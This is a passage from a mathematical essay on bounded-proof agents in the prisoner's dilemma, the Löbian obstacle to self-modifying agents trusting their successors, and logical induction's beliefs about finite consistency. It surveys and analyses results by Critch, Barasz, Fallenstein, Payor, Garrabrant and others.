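CIMCIC's undecided matches are against CupodTrollBot, DBot, EBot, CupodBot and DupocTrollBot. DupocTrollBot is like CupodTrollBot but looks for FairBot_k's code instead of CupodBot's. For the match with CupodBot, Critch and colleagues had ruled out only the outcome in which CupodBot defects and CIMCIC cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that the other three outcomes depend on which proof search succeeds. If CIMCIC finds a proof that its cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate. If it doesn't, but CupodBot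 finds a proof that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither search succeeds, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. If either search succeeded, S would have a proof, about k symbols long, of its own finite consistency up to about k. Swapping the two actions turns this match into FairBot_k against DIMDID, which therefore also has three possible outcomes.

In their main tables, Duclaux and colleagues assume that none of these proofs fits within the budget, so FairBot_k or CIMCIC defects in each of the nine matches while its opponent cooperates. They present this assumption as a convention, and none of their theorems relies on it.

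### Does Con_S(n) have a proof of about n symbols?

Duclaux and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this question is open. Pudlák's 1987 bounds come close to answering it. They show that the shortest proof of the finite consistency statement Con_S(n) has length between a constant times n/(log n)² and a constant times n, but the answer depends on the size of the constants. The bounds allow a shortest proof of n/2 symbols, in which case FairBot_k would cooperate with CupodTrollBot for all large k, but they also allow one of 2n symbols, in which case FairBot_k would defect for all large k.

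The upper bound also doesn't apply to S. According to Pudlák, it holds for sequential theories with finitely many axioms, but S includes all of PA's induction axioms. For PA, his upper bound is only polynomial. A proof of n² symbols would satisfy that bound but would be far too long for FairBot_k.

Both 1987 bounds are for a calculus with Rosser's C-rule. S uses a calculus in which proofs are trees, so each step can serve as a premise only once. Translating proofs between such calculi changes their length at most polynomially, but even a small increase in the exponent could make a proof too long to fit within k symbols. For S itself, the verification overhead of degree 16 gives a lower bound of only about n^(1/16).

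*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) still gives only a lower bound of n^ε and a polynomial upper bound on the length of the shortest proof of Con_S(n), for finitely axiomatized theories S that contain S^1_2, which supports the claim that the question is open. Even a proof of exactly n symbols might not settle the match with CupodTrollBot, because FairBot_k must prove Con_S(n) for n slightly above k in slightly fewer than k symbols.

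### PrudentBot without length limits

Proving that a proof search will fail is also difficult without length limits, and Barasz and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using a stronger theory. They object that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could safely defect and earn an extra point.

Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates exactly when two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
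- PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It needs a test involving a third program because Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts towards the agent, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot.

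The second condition needs Con(PA) because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search fails:

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects.
2. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA would be inconsistent.
3. PA + Con(PA) therefore proves that FairBot finds no proof of DefectBot's cooperation, and so defects.

PA alone can't prove this, since it never proves that a sentence is unprovable. But PA can check the proof in PA + Con(PA), so it proves that FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test. Given this, PrudentBot and FairBot each cooperate exactly when PA proves that the other does, and Löb's theorem applies as it does for two FairBots. The argument for two PrudentBots is similar. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

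Theories with further consistency axioms let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs. For example, if a FairBot searches for proofs in PA + Con(PA), proving that it defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA + Con(PA) is consistent.

### PrudentBot with a budget

Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one, here called PrudentBot_k, which cooperates if it finds a proof in S of each condition, using at most k symbols per proof. The table gives its outcomes for large k, listing its action first. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

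| Opponent | If the proofs of failure don't fit | If they fit |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DBot, CupodTrollBot, DupocTrollBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot, OBot, TitForTatBot, DIMCID | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot_k, CIMCIC, PrudentBot_k | D, D | C, C |
| EBot | D, C | C, C |
| CupodBot, DIMDID | D, C | D, D |

If the proofs don't fit within the length limit, PrudentBot_k defects against all fourteen programs. It defects even against its copy, because neither copy can prove that the other defects against DefectBot. If the proofs fit, it behaves like the original PrudentBot towards FairBot_k, its copy and CooperateBot.

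The right-hand column is barely possible for CIMCIC. It requires PrudentBot_k to prove that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot. By the AntiBot argument, any such proof is too long for CIMCIC to convert into a proof of CIMCIC's own condition within k symbols. PrudentBot_k can therefore find the proof only if its length is in a narrow range just below k.

### A stronger theory or a larger budget

Duclaux and colleagues remark that bounded programs, unlike the original PrudentBot, can't switch to a stronger system and can only use a larger budget. This is true in their framework because every program there searches for proofs in S, but limiting proof length doesn't require that restriction. PrudentBot_k could keep its budget and use S + Con(S) for the second condition.

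A single proof in S + Con(S) shows that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot for every k. Substituting a particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols, as in Pudlák's speed-up theorem for finite consistency, so the resulting proof fits within k symbols for all large k. S can check the general proof and therefore proves that FairBot_k passes the second test. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that FairBot_k and this version of PrudentBot cooperate, and a similar argument shows that two copies of this PrudentBot cooperate with each other. This PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot, because S + Con(S) proves only true sentences. This version therefore doesn't depend on whether Con_S(n) has a proof of about n symbols.

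PrudentBot can also keep a budget of k for the first condition and use a larger budget of k^d, for some fixed d, for the second. This is enough because Pudlák's polynomial upper bound for PA also holds for S. Replacing S's action constants with 0 and 1 turns a contradiction in S into one in PA that is at most polynomially longer. If proofs of Con_S(n) had n³ symbols, for example, a second budget slightly above 10^9 would be enough for k = 1,000. PA can prove that Pudlák's construction works for every n, so bounded Löb applies again. When two copies meet, each has to prove only that the other's search with budget k fails against DefectBot, so neither needs to raise its larger budget to match the other's.

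These two versions support the claim of Barasz and colleagues that their theorems hold for bounded agents with the right parameters, at least for PrudentBot's matches with FairBot, CooperateBot and a copy of itself. The extra axiom is more useful against opponents with large budgets. A proof in S + Con(S) that a FairBot with budget m defects against DefectBot needs only about log m symbols, apart from constants. The known proofs in S have length polynomial in m, so without the axiom the second budget must grow with the opponent's. But Con(S) doesn't give equally short proofs about opponents that search in S + Con(S). Against those opponents, PrudentBot would need another axiom or a larger budget.

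## Whether an agent with bounded proofs can trust its successor

PrudentBot only has to prove that one particular search will fail. An agent that builds a successor has a harder task, because the Löbian obstacle concerns everything the successor will later prove. If proofs have a length limit, the agent's theory can prove that any particular successor can be trusted, but that proof has to fit within the agent's own length limit.

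### How Löb's theorem blocks approval

The "tiling" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* is a repeating pattern of agents, each of which approves the next. Suppose an agent has a goal G and takes an action only if it has proved in the theory T that the action leads to G. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory.

1. From the successor's code, T proves that the successor takes an action b only if □(b leads to G).
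2. To conclude that the successor's actions lead to G, the agent needs "□(b leads to G) → b leads to G" for every action b that the successor might take.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if T already proves that b leads to G.

The agent can therefore approve the successor in this way only if it could justify each of the successor's possible actions itself.

Vladimir Slepnev's post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) reduces the problem to a small game. A program has to answer one of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts a given program as its successor. A program wins if it answers yes to chocolate and so does every program in every chain of accepted successors that starts from it.

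A natural strategy is a program X that says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is a winner. If T is sound, X is a winner, but T can't prove this, so X rejects an exact copy of itself. If T proved that X is a winner, it would also prove that X rejects any program R that refuses chocolate, and hence that "R is a winner" has no proof in T. But T never proves that a sentence is unprovable in T.

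The agent could instead check the successor's behaviour case by case, but then the successor would have to be small. A memory of s bits has 2^s possible states, so an agent that can examine a trillion cases could cover a memory of only about 40 bits. In the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), Yudkowsky proposes the Vingean Principle, which is that a proof about a successor should mention its actions and sensor readings only inside quantifiers. The proof should establish something about every action without listing the actions.

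### A chain of weaker theories

In that 2012 post, Benya Fallenstein describes another game, run by Professor Quirrell, a character from Harry Potter. The player starts with one point. In each round Quirrell presents a program, and the player can take the winnings, double the score or self-destruct. If the player doubles, that program makes the choice in the next round. Quirrell will make the player self-destruct if he can, so the player should double only if the program never self-destructs and doubles only when presented with programs that have the same property.

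Fallenstein starts with a hierarchy of theories. PA(0) is PA, and each PA(n + 1) adds to PA(n) the axiom "if PA(n) proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. The program AI(n) doubles the score if it finds a proof in PA(n) that the next program is safe.

AI(7) accepts AI(6) because PA(7) can prove that AI(6) accepts only programs that PA(6) proves safe. PA(7) has reflection for PA(6), so it can then prove that these programs are safe. The same argument doesn't let AI(7) accept AI(7), because PA(7) has no reflection for itself. A chain that starts with AI(7) therefore reaches AI(0) after seven replacements, and AI(0) has no reflection axioms.

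An agent that starts with PA(1000) could be replaced a thousand times, but each successor would still be able to prove less than its maker. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* proposes that an agent hold its belief in its logic's soundness outside that logic. A reply to the post objects that this only creates a larger system, which can prove the old logic's soundness but not its own. The reply is right if the agent derives conclusions from the outside belief, since the belief then works like the extra axioms of PA(n + 1).

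Fallenstein tried to stop the descent with a theory called PA_K, in which the symbol K stands for an unspecified number. PA_K has reflection for PA(K). The program AI_K accepts a program if PA_K proves that it is safe for K steps, meaning that no chain of at most K steps from it ends in self-destruction. AI_K should accept a copy of itself for the following reason:

1. A proof in PA_K assumes nothing about the value of K. Replacing K with any number n turns it into a proof in PA(n + 1).
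2. If K is above 0, replacing K with K − 1 therefore gives a proof in PA(K) that the accepted program is safe for K − 1 steps.
3. PA_K has reflection for PA(K), so it concludes that the program is safe for K − 1 steps.
4. A program that never self-destructs and accepts only programs safe for K − 1 steps is itself safe for K steps.

A notice at the top of the post warns of a problem in the proof, and Fallenstein soon published a second attempt. At least step 3 needs stronger axioms, because PA_K has reflection only for fixed sentences and the step applies it to a sentence whose code varies with K. Uniform reflection would justify this step.

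AI_K avoids a chain of ever weaker theories, but PA_K is not very strong. It proves no more than PA(1) about sentences that don't mention K.

### What a length limit changes

Let A_k be a version of X that accepts Y when it finds a proof of at most k symbols in T that Y is a winner. For theories such as PA and each particular k, Pudlák's partial truth definitions give a proof, of length polynomial in k, that every sentence with a proof of at most k symbols is true. Every program A_k accepts is then a winner, and so is A_k. An agent with a large enough budget can therefore approve A_k without knowing which programs A_k will accept, as the Vingean Principle requires.

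No single proof in T covers every k. If T were inconsistent, then for large enough k, A_k would find a proof that R is a winner and accept R. The statement "A_k is a winner for all large k" therefore implies Con(T), so T can't prove it.

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem also shows that T cannot prove the weaker statement that, for every k, if "A_k is a winner" has a proof of at most k symbols, then A_k is a winner. If T proved this, then by Critch's theorem it would also prove that A_k is a winner for all large k, which T does not prove.

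The results so far are theorems, but applying them to agents takes some inference. A designer who fixes a maximum proof length in advance needs only one instance of reflection, but a general policy of approving successors with any proof limit needs the uniform statement. A length limit therefore removes the Löbian obstacle for a fixed design, but not when the limit can keep growing from one successor to the next.

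James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) similarly suggests, with the note "citation needed", that a proof of fixed length can establish the soundness only of proofs of limited length. Gödel's second theorem supports this for any consistent T, since proving that T's proofs of every length are sound would include proving Con(T).

Payor also observes that Löb's theorem fails for separate proofs of □_n φ → φ, one for each n, and says that a clear explanation is missing. Proof length explains the failure, because the Löb argument works for a particular n only if the proof of □_n φ → φ is much shorter than n. When a consistent T refutes φ, the separate proofs are too long.

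### How many generations a budget lasts

A_k accepts a copy of itself only if the proof that A_k is a winner fits within k symbols. That proof has to establish, in effect, that T has no proof of a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols. If the proof that A_k is a winner is too long, A_k can accept only a version of itself with a smaller limit, which faces the same problem when it chooses its successor.

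Suppose the first agent has a budget of 10^6 symbols, and vouching for proofs of up to n symbols takes 3n symbols. Each successor's budget is a third of its maker's, so the twelfth successor has one symbol. If vouching takes n² symbols instead, the first three successors have 1,000, 31 and 5 symbols, and the chain effectively ends after three generations.

A proof-length limit of a few symbols is useless, so the table also counts the successors whose limit is still at least 1,000 symbols. The table uses illustrative lengths for the whole proof that the successor is safe.

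| Symbols needed to vouch for n | Budgets of the first three successors | Successors with at least 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000; 31; 5 | 1 |
| 3n | 333,333; 111,111; 37,037 | 6 |
| 1.1n | 909,090; 826,445; 751,313 | 72 |
| n + 100·log₂ n | about 998,000; 996,000; 994,000 | about 540 |
| n/2 | no reduction needed | no limit |

A larger starting limit on proof length helps much more when the number of symbols an agent needs to trust its successor grows linearly with the successor's limit, n. If each agent needs 3n symbols, the first needs about 5 × 10^8 to leave the twelfth successor with 1,000. If each needs n², the first needs about 10^12,288.

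Known results don't determine which row is realistic. Even for the theories that Pudlák's 1987 bounds cover, the required proof length could be n/2 or 3n. If it is n/2, A_k could approve copies of itself forever. The outcome depends on the same unknown as FairBot_k's match against CupodTrollBot.

The agent can't avoid this problem by allowing itself longer proofs only when it approves successors. If its successor is also allowed these longer proofs, the agent must vouch for them too, because the successor will act on them.

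It is even harder for an agent to trust a successor with a larger proof budget than its own. If the budget doubles in each generation, the agent needs a proof of length at most n/2 that it can trust its successor, where n is the successor's budget. The Friedman–Pudlák lower bound limits how much the budget can grow from one generation to the next.

Stronger axioms avoid this limit. An agent using PA(7) can approve a successor that uses PA(6) and has a budget of 10^100 symbols, because its reflection axioms cover PA(6) proofs of any length. The successor then loses one level of the hierarchy instead of part of the budget. An agent could save its levels for successors that need much larger budgets.

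The opposite problem arises when the successor uses a stronger theory than its maker. If one of Pudlák's conjectures is right, every theory S lacks polynomial-length proofs of finite reflection for some stronger theory T. If a maker using S could construct such proofs in polynomial time, it could also check particular cases of T's general theorems. When T proves a law about all numbers and each case has a short certificate, the maker could use S to prove the case for a number m in time polynomial in the number of digits of m.

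### Rules that demand less than a proof of safety

Some proposals let an agent accept copies of itself without proving that they are safe. The simplest is to accept only programs with identical code, as CliqueBot does. In the 2012 discussion, Wei Dai extended this idea to programs that the agent can prove equivalent to itself, such as versions that run faster.

Yudkowsky objected that such rules treat self-modification differently from other actions. An agent that built a copy of itself out of transistors, as an ordinary action in the world, wouldn't apply those rules to the copy. He also argued that an agent can't build a successor smarter than itself if it knows exactly what the successor will do.

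Another participant answered the second objection with a version of Quirrell's game in which the time limit grows each round and the next program arrives in encrypted form. Decrypting it takes longer each round, so the first program can't work out what most of its successors will do. It can still accept them if it proves that they follow the same rule, with the time limit as an input. This shows that a maker can approve successors that have more computing time than it does, but only if they don't change the rule.

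Slepnev looked for a more flexible rule based on Löb's theorem. The first attempt accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This rule accepts every program, including R:

1. If X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y is a winner, by the definition of a winner.
2. A proof that X accepts Y therefore gives a proof of "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", which makes X accept Y.
3. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that X accepts Y.

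Limiting proof length doesn't fix the rule. The proof in step 2 is only slightly longer than the proof it starts from, so bounded Löb applies. The program therefore accepts any given Y once its limit is large enough.

Slepnev's second rule is based on how many steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, and in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate. X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, neither can Y. X accepts a copy of itself because the condition is then trivially true. The argument that made the first rule fail no longer works, because if X accepts Y and can't lose within n steps, it follows only that Y can't lose within n − 1 steps.

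If PA is sound, this version of X is a winner. X can't lose in one step, so no program it accepts can either. X therefore can't lose in two steps, and so on. But PA can't prove that X is a winner, since PA would then prove that X rejects R and hence that PA is consistent.

Payor's rule redefines a good program as one that says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in the same sense. An agent that accepts exactly the provably good programs trivially meets this definition, so it accepts its own copy. As Payor puts it, the agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future instead of proving safety directly. Payor credits the idea to a forum comment from 13 years earlier.

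The definition refers to itself only inside the provability predicate, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that a suitable formula exists. One commenter worried that there might be many such formulas and that agents using different ones would reject each other, but withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all such formulas are provably equivalent.

Payor's agent still rejects some programs that seem acceptable, such as one that accepts a successor after proving that a proof of the successor's goodness exists. To approve this program, the agent would have to infer □φ from □□φ, which again requires it to trust its own proofs in T. Payor notes that bounded trust would help, and Pudlák's construction provides it for any fixed proof length.

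Under both Slepnev's second rule and Payor's, the proof that approves an exact copy is short, so an agent can give the copy its full proof-length limit. However, neither agent proves that every later successor will say yes to chocolate. That conclusion depends on T being sound, which someone outside the agent, such as its designer, has to assume. A length limit weakens this assumption, even when it doesn't help the agent prove its own safety. If every program in the chain is limited to proofs of k symbols, the designer only has to assume that T has no proof of a false approval condition within k symbols.

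### Tiling without proofs

An agent that relies on probabilities can accept a successor because it thinks the successor's conclusions are very likely to be true, without first proving a reflection principle. Wei Dai suggested in 2012 that such an agent might not face the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein expected similar problems with self-reference to appear once someone made the proposal precise.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents tile. The 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues sketches tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a plan for all possible observations according to its initial beliefs.

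The unsigned working note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* states a theorem that an agent with coherent initial beliefs and logical omniscience never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged. Logical omniscience means knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, so the theorem doesn't cover agents with limited proof length.

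The note tries to remove this assumption. It first shows that if one of the theorem's conditions about the agent's future choices fails by at most ε, then self-modification looks better by at most ε. It then argues that a suitable learning agent's errors, and therefore its incentive to modify itself, average out to zero over time. One version also needs the agent's choices in different situations to be statistically independent. Even if the argument is correct, a long-run average is weak evidence about any particular decision, and a single bad self-modification could be permanent.

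Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) mentions a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. A later profile, *Abram Demski*, on the website of the mentoring programme MATS, says his focus has shifted from perfecting decision theory to modelling something closer to the work of leading AI companies. In the new model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and the problem is to determine when one should trust the other.

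### The objection that real agents do not act on proofs

Proof-based agents are a poor description of how most AI systems choose their actions. Yudkowsky conceded in the 2013 post that the paper's model was far from how a realistic AI would work. One critic there argued that work on any one model of future AI was unlikely to be relevant because so many were possible, perhaps 10^10.

Yudkowsky replied that research has to start with some precise model, because its shortcomings are easier to identify. He compared the problem to chess, where anyone who can't describe a perfect player with unlimited computing power has no hope of designing a limited one. He concluded that the limits of real agents don't excuse leaving the unbounded problem unsolved.

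The comparison with chess is only partly convincing for self-trust. Unlimited computing power makes chess easier, whereas removing the limit on proof length makes self-trust harder, since T can prove reflection for proofs of up to a million symbols but not for proofs of every length. A solution for bounded agents therefore need not come from solving the unbounded problem.

Yudkowsky also argues that the risks of self-modification accumulate. If each modification has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a thousand modifications have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. Testing can reduce the risk of each modification, but a proof from true axioms adds no new independent risk at each step. Even an agent that usually relies on probabilities therefore has a reason to require proofs for changes to its own code. The argument is strongest for code running on a computer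 chip, whose behaviour is highly predictable, and much weaker for claims about the outside world.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin makes a related proposal for software that can inspect and modify itself. Every modification would have to come with a proof, so that the system's properties remained provable as it changed. Amin thinks progress in verification and large language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

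A self-modifying system doesn't need to prove its own reliability if a fixed program checks every modification for the same property. The people who install the checker have to trust its theory, but the checker only has to verify the proofs it receives. The Löbian obstacle returns if a modification can replace the checker with another that uses the same theory, and the old checker requires a proof that everything the new one will ever accept is safe.

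## Believing in finite consistency without proving it

An agent that approves successors only by proof has to fit each proof within its budget, and even the shortest proof of finite consistency may be too long. An agent that acts on probabilities does not need the proof if it has good reason to think the statement very likely. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence and revises it each day. They prove that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the algorithm assigns on day n to its theory T having no proof of a contradiction in at most f(n) symbols tends to 1.

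Ordinary probability theory can't describe this kind of uncertainty. It requires a consequence to be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so anyone certain of PA's axioms must also be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet.

### Sentences as shares

The algorithm works like a stock market. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7. We write P_n(φ) for the price on day n. A slow theorem prover supplies the evidence, and in the standard example its list on day n contains every theorem of T with a proof of at most n symbols.

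A trader is a program that writes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders may depend on all prices through day n, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in the number of shares traded.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. An outcome counts as possible if propositional logic alone doesn't rule it out given the theorems listed so far. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, and once the prover listed the sentence, every share would be worth a dollar. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

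Garrabrant and colleagues construct one as follows:

1. List all polynomial-time traders. Run each with every possible loss limit (1 dollar, 2 dollars and so on), scaling down any order that could exceed the limit.
2. Add all these orders together, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total possible loss finite. If any single trader could exploit the market, this combined trader could too.
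3. On day n, search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2^n dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist by a fixed-point theorem, which needs the orders to be continuous.

The combined trader's total gain stays below one dollar, so no trader exploits the market.

### A trader that profits from doubt

**Theorem (Garrabrant and colleagues).** Let T be a consistent theory that can represent computable functions, and let f be any computable function. Then P_n(Con_T(f(n))) tends to 1 as n grows.

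The sentence Con_T(f(n)) contains a definition of f rather than the written-out value of f(n), so a trader can write the sentence quickly even when f(n) is enormous.

Suppose the theorem were false. Then for some margin, say 10 cents, the price of Con_T(f(n)) on day n would be below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could profit from this:

1. On some day a when the price of Con_T(f(a)) is below 90 cents, the trader buys one share.
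2. It waits until the prover lists Con_T(f(a)). This eventually happens, because T can prove the sentence by the finite check.
3. The share is now worth a dollar, a gain of at least 10 cents, and the trader returns to step 1.

The trader never holds more than one unproved share, so it risks at most a dollar, but its gains have no limit. This contradicts the definition of a logical inductor.

The full proof adjusts the trader in two ways. To keep its orders continuous, the trader starts buying at 95 cents and reaches a full share at 90. It may also lack the time to check in one day whether the prover has settled a sentence, so it spreads the check over many days and treats the sentence as unproved until the check finishes. Neither adjustment prevents the trader from exploiting the market, because exploitation has no deadline.

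The same argument applies to theorems that aren't about consistency. If a polynomial-time program writes out a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, …, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction.

The inductor may believe each consistency statement long before a proof appears. By the Friedman–Pudlák lower bound, a proof of Con_T(f(n)) needs more than about f(n)^ε symbols. The values in the table are for n = 1,000 and ε = 1/2, ignoring constants and assuming that the inductor has learned each pattern by then.

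| f(n) | Proof length covered on day 1,000 | Earliest day a proof could appear |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 | 32 |
| n³ | 10^9 | about 32,000 |
| 2^n | about 10^301 | about 3 × 10^150 |
| tower of n twos | a tower of 1,000 twos | about the square root of that tower |

In the first row, a proof could already be on the list. In the other rows, the inductor believes a statement that the prover can't have proved yet.

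The theorem also covers the finite consistency of any other consistent theory whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. For example, if Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is consistent, an inductor over PA comes to believe that the theory has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols. Even if PA has no short proofs of such statements, as Pudlák conjectures for some theories, the trader can wait for an exponentially long proof.

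Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these two results are unimpressive by themselves, since a program that treated every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would satisfy both. But such a program could go on treating an inconsistent theory as consistent for a very long time. If a polynomial-time program writes out a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to have appeared by then. This guarantee requires every theory in the sequence to be inconsistent, so it isn't a general test for consistency.

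The theorem on T's own finite consistency assumes that T is consistent, so it gives no reassurance to someone who doubts T.

### The general statement stays uncertain

The price of each sentence φ converges to a limit, P_∞(φ). If the price kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. For every m, P_∞(Con_PA(m)) is 1, but P_∞(Con(PA)) is strictly between 0 and 1.

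The limit isn't 0. If the price of Con(PA) fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents and so on, never spending more than a dollar in total. PA never refutes Con(PA), so the theorems listed never rule out that all these shares will pay. The trader's possible gain is therefore unlimited, which contradicts the definition. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the limit below 1, because PA never proves Con(PA).

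The limiting prices form a probability distribution over all consistent ways of completing PA. The inductor never excludes the completions in which an infinite element codes a proof of a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method whose beliefs are logically coherent in the limit can always become certain of "for all x, φ(x)" as it sees more and more instances. A reasoner can therefore become certain of each instance without becoming certain of the general statement, just as a theory can prove each instance without proving the general statement.

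An inductor over the consistent theory PA + "PA is inconsistent" is an extreme case. Its probability that this theory is consistent tends to 0, but for every computable f, its probability that the theory is finitely consistent up to f(n) tends to 1.

An agent can rely on Con(PA) by conditioning on it, as in ordinary probability theory. The conditional prices form a logical inductor over PA + Con(PA), so conditioning has the same effect as adding Con(PA) as an axiom.

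### Trust in later beliefs

Belief in finite consistency is trust in the theorem prover. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) distinguishes it from an inductor's trust in its own reasoning as a whole, including conclusions it reaches without proof.

Let m be a much later day, such as 2^n. For any sequence of sentences φ_n that a polynomial-time program can write out, the difference between P_n(φ_n) and the inductor's expectation on day n of P_m(φ_n) tends to 0. So for large n, if the inductor's expectation on day n is that the price of φ_n will be 90 cents on day m, the price on day n is already close to 90 cents.

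A stronger result is that, roughly, if the inductor conditions on day n on its later price P_m(φ_n) being above p, it gives φ_n a probability of at least p. The exact statement uses a weight w, which is 0 if the later price is at most p, 1 if it is above p + δ, and rises steadily in between. Let v be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false, and let E_n be the inductor's expectation on day n. Then E_n(v·w) is at least p·E_n(w), apart from an error that tends to 0. Dividing by E_n(w) gives the rough version, but the result is informative only when E_n(w) is not close to 0.

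The gradual weight is needed because of sentences about the inductor's own prices. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence χ equivalent to "the price of χ on day m is below 50 cents". If the inductor learned that this price would be at least 50 cents, it should conclude that χ is false, not give it a probability of at least 0.5. With the gradual weight and p = 0.5, χ is false whenever w is above 0, so E_n(v·w) is essentially 0 and the theorem implies that E_n(w) tends to 0. The inductor therefore expects χ's later price to exceed 50 cents by only a tiny fraction of δ, if at all.

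### What Löb's theorem still rules out

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove, with or without a logical inductor, and it also limits what the inductor can become certain of. If T doesn't prove φ, then T doesn't prove □φ → φ either, so the same trading argument that applies to Con(PA) shows that P_∞(□φ → φ) is below 1.

T proves the bounded reflection principle □_k φ → φ for each particular k. So by provability induction, for any computable f, the inductor's probability on day n for □_{f(n)} φ → φ tends to 1. This holds even if φ is false, and the inductor doesn't need a short proof of the implication or a proof of φ.

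Löb's argument fails when high prices replace proofs. In that version, the self-referring sentence B is equivalent to "if the price of B on day n is at least p, then A". If T refutes A, then B is true exactly when its price on day n is below p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a sentence tends to p as n grows, and ends up so close to p that traders can't tell which side it will fall on. Löb's proof must establish B outright before it can derive A, but here the price of B stays near p, so the argument doesn't raise the price of A.

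### Unknown rates and a very long running time

None of these theorems gives a day by which a belief becomes reliable. If we replace an inductor's prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones, the result is still a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore assign probability 0 to Con_PA(1000) every day for a million years and still satisfy every theorem above.

No computable function can bound the delay for all theorems. Suppose that for every theorem φ and every margin d, we could calculate a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − d. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is provable by running two searches at once:

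- one for a proof of φ;
- one for a margin d and a day after the calculated one on which the price is 1 − d or less.

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ isn't provable, its limiting price is below 1, so the second succeeds. Together the searches would decide provability, which no algorithm can do for a consistent theory that represents computable functions, so no such bound exists. This doesn't rule out a rate for a particular sequence, such as Con_PA(2^n), but the 2016 paper doesn't give one.

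The construction is also extremely slow. To test one candidate set of prices, it checks every assignment of true and false to the sentences in the combined order. With 100 sentences there are about 10^30 assignments, and the search may have to test very many candidates. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They suggest restricting the method to a narrow domain, using only very fast traders and finding approximate prices by standard optimisation. Such a market would lose some of the guarantees, and they leave its performance to be tested by experiment.

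### Acting on prices instead of proofs

A probability can't serve as a line in a proof. If an argument uses 1,000 sentences that each have probability 0.9999, we can guarantee only that the probability of all of them being true is at least 0.9. An agent can still use such probabilities to choose actions. Levine suggests logical induction for an agent that must estimate how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate before any proof is available.

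This would help in some of the matches that depend on proving that a search fails. For every k, the finite check gives a proof of the sentence "CupodTrollBot cooperates with FairBot_k", so the probability a logical inductor assigns to that sentence on day k tends to 1 as k grows, whether or not any proof fits within k symbols.

However, the agent would lose FairBot_k's protection against defectors. Suppose it cooperates in round n exactly when its price for "my opponent cooperates" is at least 99 cents, and its opponent calculates that price and cooperates exactly when the price is below 99 cents. In every round, one player cooperates and the other defects. The price tends to 99 cents, and the opponent's overall rate of cooperation repeatedly returns to about 99 per cent. At those points, the opponent has exploited the agent in about one round in 100.

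An agent choosing a successor gains more. Let A_k be the program that accepts other programs based on PA proofs of at most k symbols. For each particular k, PA proves that A_k is a winner. So for any computable f, the probability an inductor assigns on day n to A_{f(n)} being a winner tends to 1 as n grows. The agent could approve a successor with a far larger proof-length budget than its own, and budgets would not have to shrink with each generation.

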